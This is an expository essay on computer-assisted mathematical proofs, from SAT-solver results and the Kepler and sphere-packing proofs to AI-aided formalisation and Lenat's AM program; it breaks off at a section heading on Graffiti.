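Handling many configurations at once is difficult because a swap that helps one can spoil another. This is manageable with D-reducible configurations, because at most 25 well-chosen swaps will fix any colouring of the ring. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, had shown that 2,822 of them are enough to prove the theorem. The stronger result uses 8,202. In October 2026 the same team published a faster way to carry out the swaps, and *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* reduces the time to a multiple of n, which is the best possible.

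Graph theorists have reused the ideas of Appel and Haken's 1976 proof for half a century, but every known correct proof of the four-colour theorem still uses a computer. The list of configurations for the newest result is several times as long as the 1976 list.

### How a SAT solver settles a finite question

Appel and Haken's programs were written for one problem. A SAT solver is a general program that decides whether any assignment of true/false values satisfies a logical formula, so mathematicians can use it for any finite question they can translate into such a formula.

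One example is the problem of colouring the numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no sum a + b = c, where a and b may be equal, has all its numbers in one colour. For n = 4 this is possible, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. For n = 5 the formula has five variables, each true if its number is red and false if it is blue. There are six sums: 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 4 = 5, 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5. Each sum gives two conditions, called clauses. One requires at least one of its numbers to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue.

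The two colours are interchangeable, so let 1 be red. Then:

- 1 + 1 = 2 makes 2 blue.
- 2 + 2 = 4 makes 4 red.
- 1 + 3 = 4 makes 3 blue.
- 1 + 4 = 5 makes 5 blue.
- 2 + 3 = 5 is now entirely blue, which breaks the rule.

So no colouring exists for n = 5. Each step uses unit propagation, which means that when every option in a clause but one has failed, the last one must hold. In harder problems, propagation stops before it reaches a contradiction, so the solver tries a value for some variable and continues propagating. If that leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a clause that rules out the combination of values responsible, then backtracks.

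When the answer is yes, the solver prints a colouring that anyone can check. When the answer is no, it can print the list of clauses it added, ending with a clause that has no options left. A separate, much simpler program can check that list line by line.

The toy case also has a better explanation. Take six points numbered 0 to 5, and colour the line between two points with the colour of their difference. Five lines leave any given point, so at least three of them have the same colour, say red. If a red line joins two of the points at the other ends of these three lines, those two points and the starting point form a red triangle. Otherwise the three end points form a blue triangle. In both cases, if the triangle's corners are p < q < r, the numbers q − p, r − q and r − p all have the same colour, and (q − p) + (r − q) = r − p.

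For any number of colours, enough points will force a one-colour triangle. Three colours need 17 points. Tatarevic (2026) proved in October that 60 are enough for four colours, in *An upper bound of 60 for the Ramsey number R(3,3,3,3)*. A counting argument then shows that 297 are enough for five.

| Colours | Largest n with a valid colouring | Upper limit from the triangle argument |
|---|---|---|
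| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 44 | 58 |
| 5 | 160 | 295 |

The triangle argument explains why there is a limit for any number of colours, but its estimate soon becomes poor. A SAT solver established that the exact value for five colours is 160. Its proof fills two petabytes, according to Yu and Jia, but doesn't explain why the limit has that value.

### Pythagorean triples

No argument as simple as the one for a + b = c is known for a² + b² = c². Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the positive whole numbers can be coloured with two colours so that no a, b and c satisfying this second equation share a colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that they cannot. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for 1 to 7,825. Previously, nobody knew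 whether there was a limit, and the best known colouring stopped at 7,664.

The formula for 7,825 has two clauses for each triple. Heule and colleagues first dropped triples that could not affect the answer, which left 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. They then split the problem into a million parts by fixing the colours of selected numbers, and ran a solver on each part. With the standard rule for choosing those numbers, the computation would have taken an estimated 300,000 processor hours. After some tuning by hand, it took about 35,000, or two days on 800 processor cores.

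The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. The team generated and checked all of it, and published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can rebuild it. The program that writes the formula is only 19 lines long, so a person can check that the formula describes the right problem.

There is a partial explanation for why 7,825 fails. Once you fix the colour of one number, 2,304 others each have only one possible colour in any valid colouring of 1 to 7,824. Among these, 5,180 and 5,865 always share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 always share the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so either colour for 7,825 would complete a triple of a single colour. This argument is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why those four numbers must be coloured that way, and for that we have only the computation.

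Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They ask whether a readable proof exists, or whether splitting the problem into a vast number of cases is the best anyone can do. They also conjecture that there is a limit for every number of colours, but nothing in the proof for two colours helps with three. Other researchers have reused the solving technique, but the proof fails all the tests of insight and provides only verification.

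### Keller's conjecture

In 1930 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that whenever equal cubes, all facing the same way, fill n-dimensional space without gaps, at least two of them share a complete face. In the plane, this means that any tiling by equal squares has two that share a whole edge. Oskar Perron proved the conjecture up to dimension 6 in 1940. Jeffrey Lagarias and Peter Shor disproved it in dimensions 10 and above in 1992, and John Mackey disproved it in dimensions 8 and above in 2002, which left only dimension 7 open.

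There are infinitely many ways to arrange the cubes, so a computer could not try them all. Sándor Szabó showed in 1986 that it is enough to study tilings that repeat, and he and Keresztély Corrádi then turned the question into one about graphs. If the pattern repeats every two units in each direction, one period contains 2ⁿ cubes. With s different offsets allowed in each direction, the possible positions can be numbered from 0 to 2s − 1, so that positions whose numbers differ by s are exactly one unit apart.

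Each vertex of the graph is a possible cube, described by its n positions. An edge joins two cubes if they differ by exactly s in some direction, so they don't overlap, and differ in at least one other direction, so they don't share a face. A counterexample to Keller's conjecture is a set of 2ⁿ vertices that are all joined to one another. Lagarias, Shor and Mackey found their counterexamples in these graphs.

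For dimension 7, mathematicians still had to limit the number of offsets. *On Keller's conjecture in dimension seven* (Kisielewicz and Łysakowska, 2014) dealt with tilings in which exactly five offsets occur together somewhere. That left graphs with four offsets to search, and Kisielewicz later reduced the number of offsets to three. The remaining question was whether a graph with 6⁷ = 279,936 vertices contains 128 that are all joined to one another.

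Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019), in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*, answered no. Their formula has 39,424 variables and uses the fact that such a set must contain exactly one vertex from each of 128 known groups. With a general-purpose method for skipping equivalent cases, the search took a few processor years. The team then adapted Perron's 1940 arguments to show that three of the cubes can always have nearly fixed positions, and worked out further symmetries by computer. This cut the solving time to about 43 processor hours.

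The team also ran the larger searches with four and six offsets, so that the result would not depend on the latest reduction. A formally verified program checked the solver's proofs, but no program had checked the step from tilings to graphs or the argument about the first three cubes, so people had to read those. To test their formulas, the team entered Mackey's arrangement for dimension 8, and the solver confirmed in under a second that it works.

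The search settled dimension 7 without explaining why it behaves like dimension 6 and unlike dimension 8. The insight in this case is in the reduction, which humans devised. It can be explained briefly, and mathematicians used it both to find counterexamples and to rule them out.

### A short proof from EQP

The Robbins problem is a useful test of whether size is what makes these proofs hard to understand, because the machine's proof was short.

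Boolean algebra is the algebra of "or" (∨), "and" and "not" (¬). In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether all its laws follow from just three: x ∨ y = y ∨ x, (x ∨ y) ∨ z = x ∨ (y ∨ z), and

¬(¬(x ∨ y) ∨ ¬(x ∨ ¬y)) = x

The third law is easy to check when x and y are ordinary true/false values. The hard part was proving that every system that obeys all three laws also obeys the other laws of Boolean algebra. Alfred Tarski and others worked on the problem without success.

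Steve Winker simplified the Robbins problem by proving that a system obeying the three laws is Boolean if it contains any two elements c and d with c ∨ d = c. In October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that such a pair always exists. The search took about eight days. The resulting derivation has about a dozen main steps, each following from earlier equations by substitution, so a patient reader can check it by hand.

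For any element x, one can take c = x ∨ x and d = ¬(¬(x ∨ x ∨ x) ∨ x). In Boolean algebra d is "false", so c ∨ d = c is obvious. Without Boolean algebra, the three laws give no reason to try this d, and the equations leading to it are longer and look no more natural. A reader who has checked every line still can't explain why the three laws are enough.

Bernd Dahn and Louis Kauffman later reworked EQP's proof to make it easier for people to follow, which shows that the original, though short, left something to explain. The original met Tymoczko's demand that people be able to survey a proof, but it gave them little insight. McCune and others went on to use automated provers to find very short sets of laws for Boolean algebra, but they were mainly reusing the programs.

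### SAT solvers with language models

People can also use a SAT solver to collect examples, then look for a general argument that doesn't need the solver. Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues did this at Carnegie Mellon University, with the help of language models, in *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (2026). They were answering a common criticism of SAT proofs, that settling small cases does not lead to general theorems.

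Some graphs have no s vertices all joined to one another and no t vertices with no edges between them. Such a graph is doubly saturated if adding any edge would create the first kind of group and removing any edge would create the second. A ring of five vertices is the simplest example, with s = t = 3. Charles Grinstead and Sam Roberts found three more in 1982 and asked whether there were others.

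For s = 4 and t = 5, a SAT solver showed that no example has 18 or fewer vertices. At 19 vertices it ran for a day without an answer. Some of the smaller examples were circular, meaning that their vertices can be placed around a circle so that whether an edge joins two of them depends only on the distance between them. The team guessed that the next example would be circular too, and found it. ChatGPT then wrote a specialised search program that found circular examples for every t from 6 to 12. It identified that all nine examples had 6t − 11 vertices and, after some prompting towards the more promising approaches, found a rule for the distances that fitted all of them. It could not prove that the rule always works. A later version of ChatGPT proved this and simplified the rule.

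The simplified version has 6m + 1 vertices around a circle, where m = t − 2. Two vertices are joined if the shorter distance between them around the circle is m or anything from 2m + 1 to 3m. No four vertices can all be joined to one another. If they were, the four gaps between consecutive vertices would add up to 6m + 1, and each gap would be either m or at least 2m + 1. Two gaps larger than m would make the total at least 6m + 2, so at least three gaps must equal m. Two of those are next to each other, so their outer ends are 2m apart, and vertices at that distance are not joined.

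The rest of the proof is about as simple. Harmonic's system Aristotle turned it into more than a thousand lines of Lean. The general proof works for every t from 4 up and doesn't rely on the SAT results. It passes the test of a short explanation, and a rule found from nine cases correctly predicted all the others. It is too recent to judge by reuse. Przybocki and colleagues also propose a rule for s = 3 and odd t from 17 up, which they have checked in the 24 cases up to t = 63. Those cases are not convincing on their own, since the Mertens conjecture also held in every case checked before it was disproved.

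Language models can also help produce a larger exhaustive proof, as they did for Tatarevic's four-colour bound in the table above. Suppose someone has coloured the lines between 60 points with four colours and made no one-colour triangle. Each point has at most 16 lines of any one colour. If a point has 15 or 16 lines of one colour, the colours among the points at their other ends must follow one of two known patterns, with one point missing if there are only 15. The proof assigns a "ticket" from the point to the other end of each of these lines. The total number of tickets sent must equal the total received, much as discharging leaves the total charge unchanged. Most of the computation shows that points of certain kinds always receive fewer tickets than they send, and the rest of the proof deals with the other kinds.

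GPT and Claude models contributed to the mathematical reductions, which left 296,081 formulas. Two SAT solvers refuted all of them, taking about 872 and 1,536 processor hours. Lean checks the reductions but not the solver runs. Mathematicians now know that the smallest number of points that forces a one-colour triangle is between 51 and 60. The previous upper bound, from 2004, was 62.

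## Sphere packing: one proof by exhaustion and one guided by numerical clues

Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture in 1998 much as Appel and Haken had proved the four-colour theorem, by using computers to rule out a finite list of cases. The conjecture, which Johannes Kepler published in 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger fraction of space than stacking them in a pyramid, like cannonballs, which fills π/√18, or about 74.05%.

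In 2016, Maryna Viazovska answered the same question in dimension 8 with a much shorter proof. Large computations mattered here too, but they came years earlier and gave clues to what a proof would have to contain.

### Hales's proof in three dimensions

A ball's Voronoi cell is the region of space closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. If no cell could be smaller than the cells in Kepler's packing, the conjecture would follow at once, and this argument does work for discs in the plane. In space, however, twelve balls can surround a thirteenth so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller than the cells in Kepler's packing. The ball fills 75.5% of it. Regular dodecahedra don't fit together to fill space, so the cells nearby have to be larger, and a proof must show that they make up for the small one.

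László Fejes Tóth proposed averaging over neighbouring cells in 1953 and was the first to suggest using a computer. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that he and his student Samuel Ferguson put much of their effort into finding a better way to divide up space. With a good division, they had to study only one ball and its near neighbours.

A later version of Hales's proof makes this local problem easy to state. Each ball has radius 1, so centres are at least 2 apart. A neighbour of a chosen ball scores 1 if its centre is at distance 2, and the score falls linearly to 0 at distance 2.52. The claim, which Hales calls the local annulus inequality, is that the scores never add up to more than 12. In Kepler's packing each ball touches twelve others and the next-nearest centres are 2.83 away, so the total is exactly 12. The Kepler conjecture follows from the local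 annulus inequality and some further inequalities.

The proof assumes that some arrangement scores more than 12. At most 15 neighbouring balls are needed, and they give a planar graph with one vertex per ball. Geometric constraints leave only finitely many possible graphs, and a program lists them all. The original list had more than 5,000 graphs, and the later version has 18,762.

For each graph, the distances and angles between the balls would have to satisfy a system of nonlinear inequalities. Another program replaces these with weaker linear ones. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints, can then determine whether the weaker system has a solution. If it has none, neither does the original system, so no arrangement of balls has that graph. Otherwise, the program splits the case into smaller cases and tests each one.

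The proof also relies on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities in up to six variables. Computers prove these with interval arithmetic, which works with ranges instead of rounded numbers. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the method by showing that x − arctan x is positive for x between 1 and 2. Since arctan x lies between 0.785 and 1.108, the difference is at least 1 − 1.108, or about −0.11, which is too low to show that it is positive. Splitting the range at 1.5 gives lower limits of about 0.01 and 0.39 on the two halves, which proves the inequality. The actual programs use a sharper estimate so they need fewer splits.

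### From the referees to Flyspeck

Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for years until, in Hales's words, they "became exhausted and quit". They were "99 percent certain" that it was correct, according to Nautilus' *The Elegance of a Stupid Question* (2026). The full proof appeared in 2006, although the referees had not fully certified it.

Hales had already announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003, to have proof assistants check both the text and the calculations. An international team finished it in 2014, after about 20 person-years of work and half a million lines of code. Checking the nonlinear inequalities took about 5,000 processor hours.

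Flyspeck checked a revised version of the 1998 proof, not the original. As Hales prepared the original for formalisation, the text grew to nearly 600 pages. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a new way of dividing space that made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer calculations, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant one in the original argument. They also found a bug in the program that lists the graphs. The bug hadn't affected the 1998 proof, but it had caused an early draft of the new one to miss two graphs. The team used two proof assistants and translated the statement of the graph classification from one to the other by hand, which Hales calls the weakest link in the project.

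The local annulus inequality from Hales's work settled two conjectures besides Kepler's. One states that no Voronoi cell has a smaller surface area than the regular dodecahedron around a ball. The other states that if every ball in a packing touches twelve others, the packing consists of hexagonal layers. Flyspeck also produced a large library of formal geometry and a general tool for proving nonlinear inequalities.

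The proof is weaker as an explanation. Its strategy takes a few minutes to describe, but only the calculations establish that every graph on the list fails. Hales told Nautilus that after living with the proof every day for so long, "it had all become very obvious to me". Twelve expert referees spent years on it without it becoming obvious to them, so whatever understanding he had was hard to pass on.

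### The Cohn–Elkies bound

In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published a method for proving upper limits on packing density in any dimension without listing arrangements. It needs only one suitable function. *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing* (Cohn, 2016) briefly explains the method.

The Fourier transform of f describes how f is built from waves of different frequencies. It is

f̂(y) = ∫ f(x) e^(−2πi⟨x, y⟩) dx,

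where ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product of x and y. Suppose that f is smooth, that f and all its derivatives shrink faster than any power of the distance from the origin, and that for some positive r:

- f(0) = f̂(0) > 0
- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ r
- f̂(y) ≥ 0 for every y

Then no packing has density greater than the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius r/2. The smaller r is, the better the bound.

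The proof is simplest when the centres form a lattice Λ, the set of all whole-number combinations of n independent vectors. Let V be the volume of space per lattice point, and scale the lattice so that its shortest nonzero vector has length r. Balls of radius r/2 then just touch, and the density is the volume of one ball divided by V, so we only need to show that V ≥ 1.

The dual lattice Λ* consists of the points whose inner product with every point of Λ is a whole number. The Poisson summation formula relates sums over the two lattices:

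Σ f(x) over x in Λ = (1/V) × Σ f̂(y) over y in Λ*

On the left, every point except 0 is at least r from the origin and contributes zero or less, so the sum is at most f(0). On the right, no term is negative, so the sum is at least f̂(0)/V. Therefore f(0) ≥ f̂(0)/V, and since f(0) and f̂(0) are equal and positive, V ≥ 1. A similar argument covers repeating packings with several balls in each period, which can come as close as you like to the best possible density.

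In one dimension the balls are intervals, which can fill the whole line. Let f(x) be 1 − |x| for x between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Its Fourier transform, f̂(y) = (sin πy / πy)², is never negative and equals 1 at y = 0. This f has corners, but the theorem also holds under weaker conditions that allow them. Here r = 1, and the bound is the length of an interval of radius 1/2, which is 1, the exact maximum density. The proof drops every term except those at the origin, but the dropped terms are all zero here because f and f̂ are zero at every nonzero integer.

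### Near-equality in dimensions 8 and 24

In most dimensions nobody knows the best f, so researchers search by computer, usually among polynomials in |x|² multiplied by e^(−π|x|²). The table uses figures Cohn gave in 2016.

| Dimension | Best known density | Cohn–Elkies bound | Bound divided by density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7405 | 0.7797 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 0.2953 | 0.3275 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 0.253669507 | 0.253669508 | 1.00 |
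| 9 | 0.1458 | 0.1946 | 1.33 |
| 23 | 0.001905 | 0.002684 | 1.41 |
| 24 | 0.0019295743 | 0.0019295744 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.000677 | 0.001384 | 2.04 |

The last digits in dimensions 8 and 24 differ only because Cohn rounded the bounds up and the densities down. The packings in these dimensions come from two very symmetrical lattices, E₈ and the Leech lattice. The first calculations put the bound for dimension 8 within a factor of 1.000001 of the density of E₈, according to Viazovska's *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (2016). Cohn and Abhinav Kumar later reduced the factors to 1 + 10⁻¹⁴ for E₈ and 1 + 1.65 × 10⁻³⁰ for the Leech lattice, as *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes* (2012) reports.

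For practical purposes, this settled how dense a packing can be in these two dimensions. But nobody could explain why the bound was so good there. The theorem doesn't involve E₈, the Leech lattice or any special dimension, and in dimension 9 the bound is a third higher than the best known density.

Cohn and Elkies also knew of a precedent, which they described in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*. A related method had already solved the kissing problem in dimensions 8 and 24, finding the largest number of balls that can touch one ball of the same size. Because the answer must be a whole number, a bound less than 1 too high would have been enough, but the method gave the exact answer. In most dimensions, it doesn't give a whole number. Cohn and Elkies conjectured that in dimensions 8 and 24 some f, soon known as a "magic function", would also give the exact packing density.

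Close agreement alone could not prove this. Cohn asks why the numbers couldn't match for a hundred decimal places and then differ. In dimension 16, r² should be 3 if the pattern holds, but the best value found is about 3.0253. Still, this evidence was much better than the table for the Mertens conjecture, which showed only that no counterexample had turned up yet. For sphere packing, researchers had a proved upper bound and a known packing that gave a lower bound, and the gap between them kept shrinking as the calculations improved.

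### How Viazovska found the function

The proof of the bound also shows what a magic function must look like. If the bound is exact, all the discarded terms must be zero, as they are in the one-dimensional example. E₈ is its own dual, and the distances between its points are √2, √4, √6 and so on. We can assume that f depends only on distance. Then both f and f̂ must be zero at all these distances, touching zero without changing sign, except that f changes sign at √2. Giving either function the right zeros is easy, but doing it for both at once is very hard, because changing one changes the other.

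Cohn and Stephen Miller approximated the magic functions by forcing polynomials times e^(−π|x|²) to have many of the required zeros. They scaled f so that f(0) = 1, and in dimension 8 their numerical results pointed to

f(x) = 1 − (27/10)|x|² + …

f̂(x) = 1 − (3/2)|x|² + …

In dimension 24 the corresponding fractions seemed to be 14347/5460 and 205/156, which suggested that the function had a hidden structure. Mathematicians might have been able to work out the whole function from its coefficients if the later ones had also been fractions, but those seemed to be irrational.

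Number theorists had hoped since 2003 that the structure would come from modular forms. A modular form of weight k is a function φ of a complex number z with positive imaginary part that satisfies φ(z + 1) = φ(z) and φ(−1/z) = z^k φ(z), along with a growth condition. These conditions are so restrictive that a few facts can determine a modular form completely. For example, the numbers of points of E₈ at each distance from the origin are the coefficients of a modular form of weight 4, and there is only one such form whose first coefficient is 1. It follows that E₈ has 240 points at distance √2 from the origin and 2,160 at distance 2.

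The functions e^(−πt|x|²), which are bell curves of different widths, link modular forms to Fourier transforms. In dimension 8, the transform of such a curve is t⁻⁴ e^(−π|y|²/t), another bell curve. If f is a mixture of these curves with weights g(t), then f̂ is the mixture with weights t²g(1/t). Taking g from a modular form relates g(1/t) to g(t), so one can make f̂ equal f or −f. But this does not control the zeros of f, and it uses only the modular form's transformation rule for −1/z.

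Viazovska inserted the zeros directly by multiplying the mixture by sin²(π|x|²/2), which touches zero at exactly the required distances. The transform is then no longer simple to calculate, but the sine factor can be written using e^(πi|x|²). Multiplying e^(πi|x|²z) by e^(πi|x|²) replaces z with z + 1, so the other rule for modular forms becomes useful. She used integrals along paths in the complex plane to find conditions on g under which f̂ still equals f or −f. The magic function is the sum of one function of each kind.

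The sine factor also produces unwanted zeros at the origin and at √2, but the integral grows without limit there and cancels them. To finish, she had to show that f and f̂ have the right signs. This reduced to two inequalities about modular forms and their close relatives, which a finite calculation could confirm.

Viazovska posted the proof on 14 March 2016, and several people understood it within days. Within a week she, Cohn, Kumar, Miller and Danylo Radchenko had adapted it to dimension 24, using the fractions from the numerical work to help choose the right modular forms. The exact formulas also explained where the fractions came from. This is insight by any of the tests used so far, although the proof leaves open why dimensions 8 and 24 are special, which Cohn says nobody really knows.

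### What the method has led to

*From sphere packing to Fourier interpolation* (Cohn, 2024) describes how the method grew into a subject called Fourier interpolation. For example, Radchenko and Viazovska proved that an even, rapidly decreasing function on the line is determined by its values and its Fourier transform's values at √0, √1, √2, √3 and so on. The five mathematicians who solved the 24-dimensional case later showed that E₈ and the Leech lattice also minimise energy for a wide range of repulsive forces.

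The bound was also useful in physics. *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* (2019) shows that the Cohn–Elkies problem corresponds to one in the modular bootstrap, a method for working out which quantum theories are consistent. In *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap*, Afkhami-Jeddi, Cohn and colleagues (2020) explored this connection numerically and found that, below dimension 180, the bound could be exact only in dimensions 1, 2, 8 and 24. They also extrapolated to high dimensions and conjectured how fast the best possible bound shrinks.

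An internal OpenAI model proved this conjecture, and the proof is one of ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* starts the argument from g = f̂ − f. The conditions on f make g zero at the origin and never negative at distance r or more, and the transform of g is −g. The integral of g is therefore zero, so its negative part, which lies entirely within distance r of the origin, is as large as its positive part. The model proved that in high dimensions such a function has almost none of its total size within distance c√n if c is less than 1/π. Therefore r is at least about √n/π, and a separate construction comes arbitrarily close to this bound.

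The resulting limit on density is roughly 2^(−0.6044n), which improves on the exponent of 0.5990 that had stood since 1978. A short argument shows that no other choice of f can improve the new exponent. It is too early to say much about how others will reuse the result, but *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound* (2026) built on it the same month, constructing functions with the same rate for a related problem about the distances between pairs of balls.

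Researchers are also finding out where the bound fails. An AI research agent described in *Epi* (2026) proved that the bound can't give the exact density in dimensions 10 and 11. Jumagulov (2026) showed in *A dual linear programming bound for sphere packing in dimension 36* that the bound in that dimension is at least 32.91 times the density of the best known packing. *Improved lattice-packing bounds in small dimensions* (2026) improves the bound for lattices in many dimensions. A lattice can't have too many short vectors, so the argument still works if f is positive for a short interval beyond r. GPT-6 Astra carried out the numerical exploration for that paper.

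### Why dimension 3 needed cases and dimension 8 did not

Viazovska's proof does not seem to have come from Hales's, although Nautilus reports Jeremy Avigad's view that Hales's proof led to new insights, including her work. Her proof uses neither Hales's division of space nor his list of graphs. In his 2021 essay, Avigad himself traces her proof to the Cohn–Elkies method and the numerical work of Cohn and Miller.

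Hales's programs checked whether each graph could come from an arrangement that beats Kepler's. None could, and the finished check left nothing to follow up. Cohn and Miller's programs approximated a single unknown function. The theory already specified the function's zeros, so researchers could compare each proposed formula with what they knew about the function. Finding the formula also gave them a method.

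Hales told Nautilus that he had hoped for a conventional proof, but he couldn't have used the same method. In dimension 3 the best Cohn–Elkies bound is about 5% too high, and Rupert Li proved in 2022 that no choice of f can lower it to the true density. Dimensions 8 and 24 are rare exceptions, and people noticed them because they had computed the bound in many dimensions and compared it with the best known packings. Someone who had looked only at dimension 12, where the bound is 69% higher than the best known density, would have had no reason to look for a magic function.

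Dimension 4 may also need a proof by cases. In *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture*, Bhattacharjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) present a proof that the best density in that dimension is π²/16, or about 0.617. They argue that no Voronoi cell is smaller than those in the best known packing, the simple approach that fails in dimension 3. The proof has separate cases for balls that touch at most 22 others, exactly 23 and exactly 24, and the last two cases depend on large computed certificates. Lean checks only parts of the argument, so the problem is best treated as open until other mathematicians confirm the rest.

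### Formalising Viazovska's proof

Because nobody seriously doubted Viazovska's proof, she and Sidharth Hariharan had a different aim from Hales when they started formalising it in March 2024. They wanted a readable Lean version that others could reuse. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that people had written about 20,000 lines and a detailed plan when Gauss, an AI system made by Math, Inc., took over. Gauss completed the formal proof in five days, bringing it to 80,000 lines, later cut to 60,000. According to Math, Inc. (2026), Gauss then formalised the dimension 24 proof from the published paper in two weeks, bringing the total to about 200,000 lines.

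This is far faster than Flyspeck, even allowing for the human groundwork in dimension 8. Gauss's proofs verified both theorems but did less for the project's original aims. Some run to hundreds of lines, while others establish trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or repeat results already in Lean's library. Hariharan and colleagues found that cleaning up and shortening the code was harder than generating it, and they are still working out how closely it follows the proof they had planned.

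Hales had to do much of that work before Flyspeck could finish. Every week he asked whether it would help more to revise the mathematics or to formalise the proof he had, and until shortly before the end he concluded that revising would help more. The revised proof includes the local annulus inequality, which settled two more conjectures.

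## Programs that generate conjectures: AM, Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine

In the cases so far, people chose the question and used computers to help answer it. Other researchers have tried to make computers propose the questions too. *Automated conjecturing in mathematics with TxGraffiti* (2024) traces this work to the late 1950s, when Hao Wang's Program II printed large numbers of statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Few were mathematically interesting, and the program had no good way to pick those out.

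### How AM chose what to study

Douglas Lenat wrote AM at Stanford to model how mathematicians arrive at new concepts. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that started with 115 concepts, such as sets, equality and substitution, and had no information about numbers or proofs. Each concept was a record with 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on, most of which were empty. AM only filled slots, but filling one often meant creating a new concept with empty slots of its own.

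AM used 242 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Under one rule, AM should try to generalise a concept that has very few examples. Under another, if a function's values can be ordered, AM should look at the inputs that give extreme values. A rule could fill a slot, create a concept or add a task to a list called the agenda. Each task had a list of reasons for doing it and a priority, which AM calculated from those reasons and the worth of the concepts involved. AM repeatedly carried out the task with the highest priority.

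Lenat's thesis includes part of a session in which AM finds the prime numbers. AM had just defined the divisors of a number and collected 26 examples. The rule about extreme values led it to numbers with very few divisors. It found that only 1 has a single divisor, and that its 11 examples of numbers with three divisors were all squares of numbers with exactly two. AM estimated the chance of a coincidence at below one in a thousand and raised the score for "numbers with 2 divisors" from 100 to 600. Lenat then typed in the name "Primes".

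AM next examined all the ways to write a number as a product. For 12 these are 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. It proposed 13 patterns, and only two held for all 26 numbers it had examples for. One was that at least one of a number's products always consists entirely of primes. AM then found that each number above 1 has only one such product, which is the unique factorisation theorem. The same steps with addition in place of multiplication led to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM rated unique factorisation likely to be useful and Goldbach's conjecture likely to be useless, because a rule had marked conjectures linking primes to multiplication as promising.

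The scores did help AM. When Lenat made it alternate between the best task and a random one, it took about twice as long, which suggests that the random tasks contributed almost nothing. But the scores also led to poor choices. AM dropped exponentiation after finding no obvious properties of it. It ignored the ways of splitting a number into a sum, a rich subject, and spent time on numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way. It also invented an operation that tests whether two things are equal and inserts "true" or "false" into a set.

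### Why AM stalled

AM never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or even "greater than", so its number theory stalled. Lenat found that it performed worse the further it moved from its starting concepts. Its heuristics had been written for sets and simple operations, and it could not produce good new ones for the subjects it had reached. On its own, it found no mathematics that was new to mathematicians. It did lead Lenat to study numbers with unusually many divisors, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had written about those in 1915.

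It is also hard to say how much of the work was AM's. The user could interrupt at any time and name a concept, which AM then treated as interesting. In *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh counted 43 heuristics for rating a concept and found that 33 of them based the rating on how interesting something else was. Naming one concept could therefore steer much of the search. They also quote Lenat as saying that AM's best examples were "brought to full fruition only by a human developer".

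The step from sets to numbers depended on a person too. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, examined the rule responsible, which replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so any list of three items became T T T. Lenat called these lists of Ts "Numbers", and this label connected T T T to everything that comes in threes. AM used the rule once. The rule could recognise only a few built-in kinds of grouping, and it couldn't work on the lists it had produced.

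Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained more broadly that AI researchers were building large, impressive programs without stating clearly what theory the programs embodied, which gave others little to build on. They cited AM as an example of impressive performance from obscure techniques. Lenat conceded that his account was somewhat sloppy. His thesis sometimes listed a single block of code as several rules, and if each block counts as one rule, AM had about 150.

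Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which traced much of AM's success to how it represented concepts. Lenat had already explained why in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on AM's successor. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by changing the code slightly. Lisp is so close to mathematics that these changes often produced something useful.

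For example, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if neither is empty and their first items match and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. Deleting the condition that the first items match leaves a test for whether two lists have the same length, which is the idea behind counting.

Lenat expected a program could find new heuristics in the same way, and built EURISKO to do it. But small changes to the code for a heuristic almost always gave useless rules, or worse. He had to design a new language for heuristics before small changes usually produced something meaningful. So AM's early success did not show that its method would work on other subjects. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. That was a little harsh on Lenat and Haase, who had both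 gone back to look for the causes.

### Graffiti and its filter

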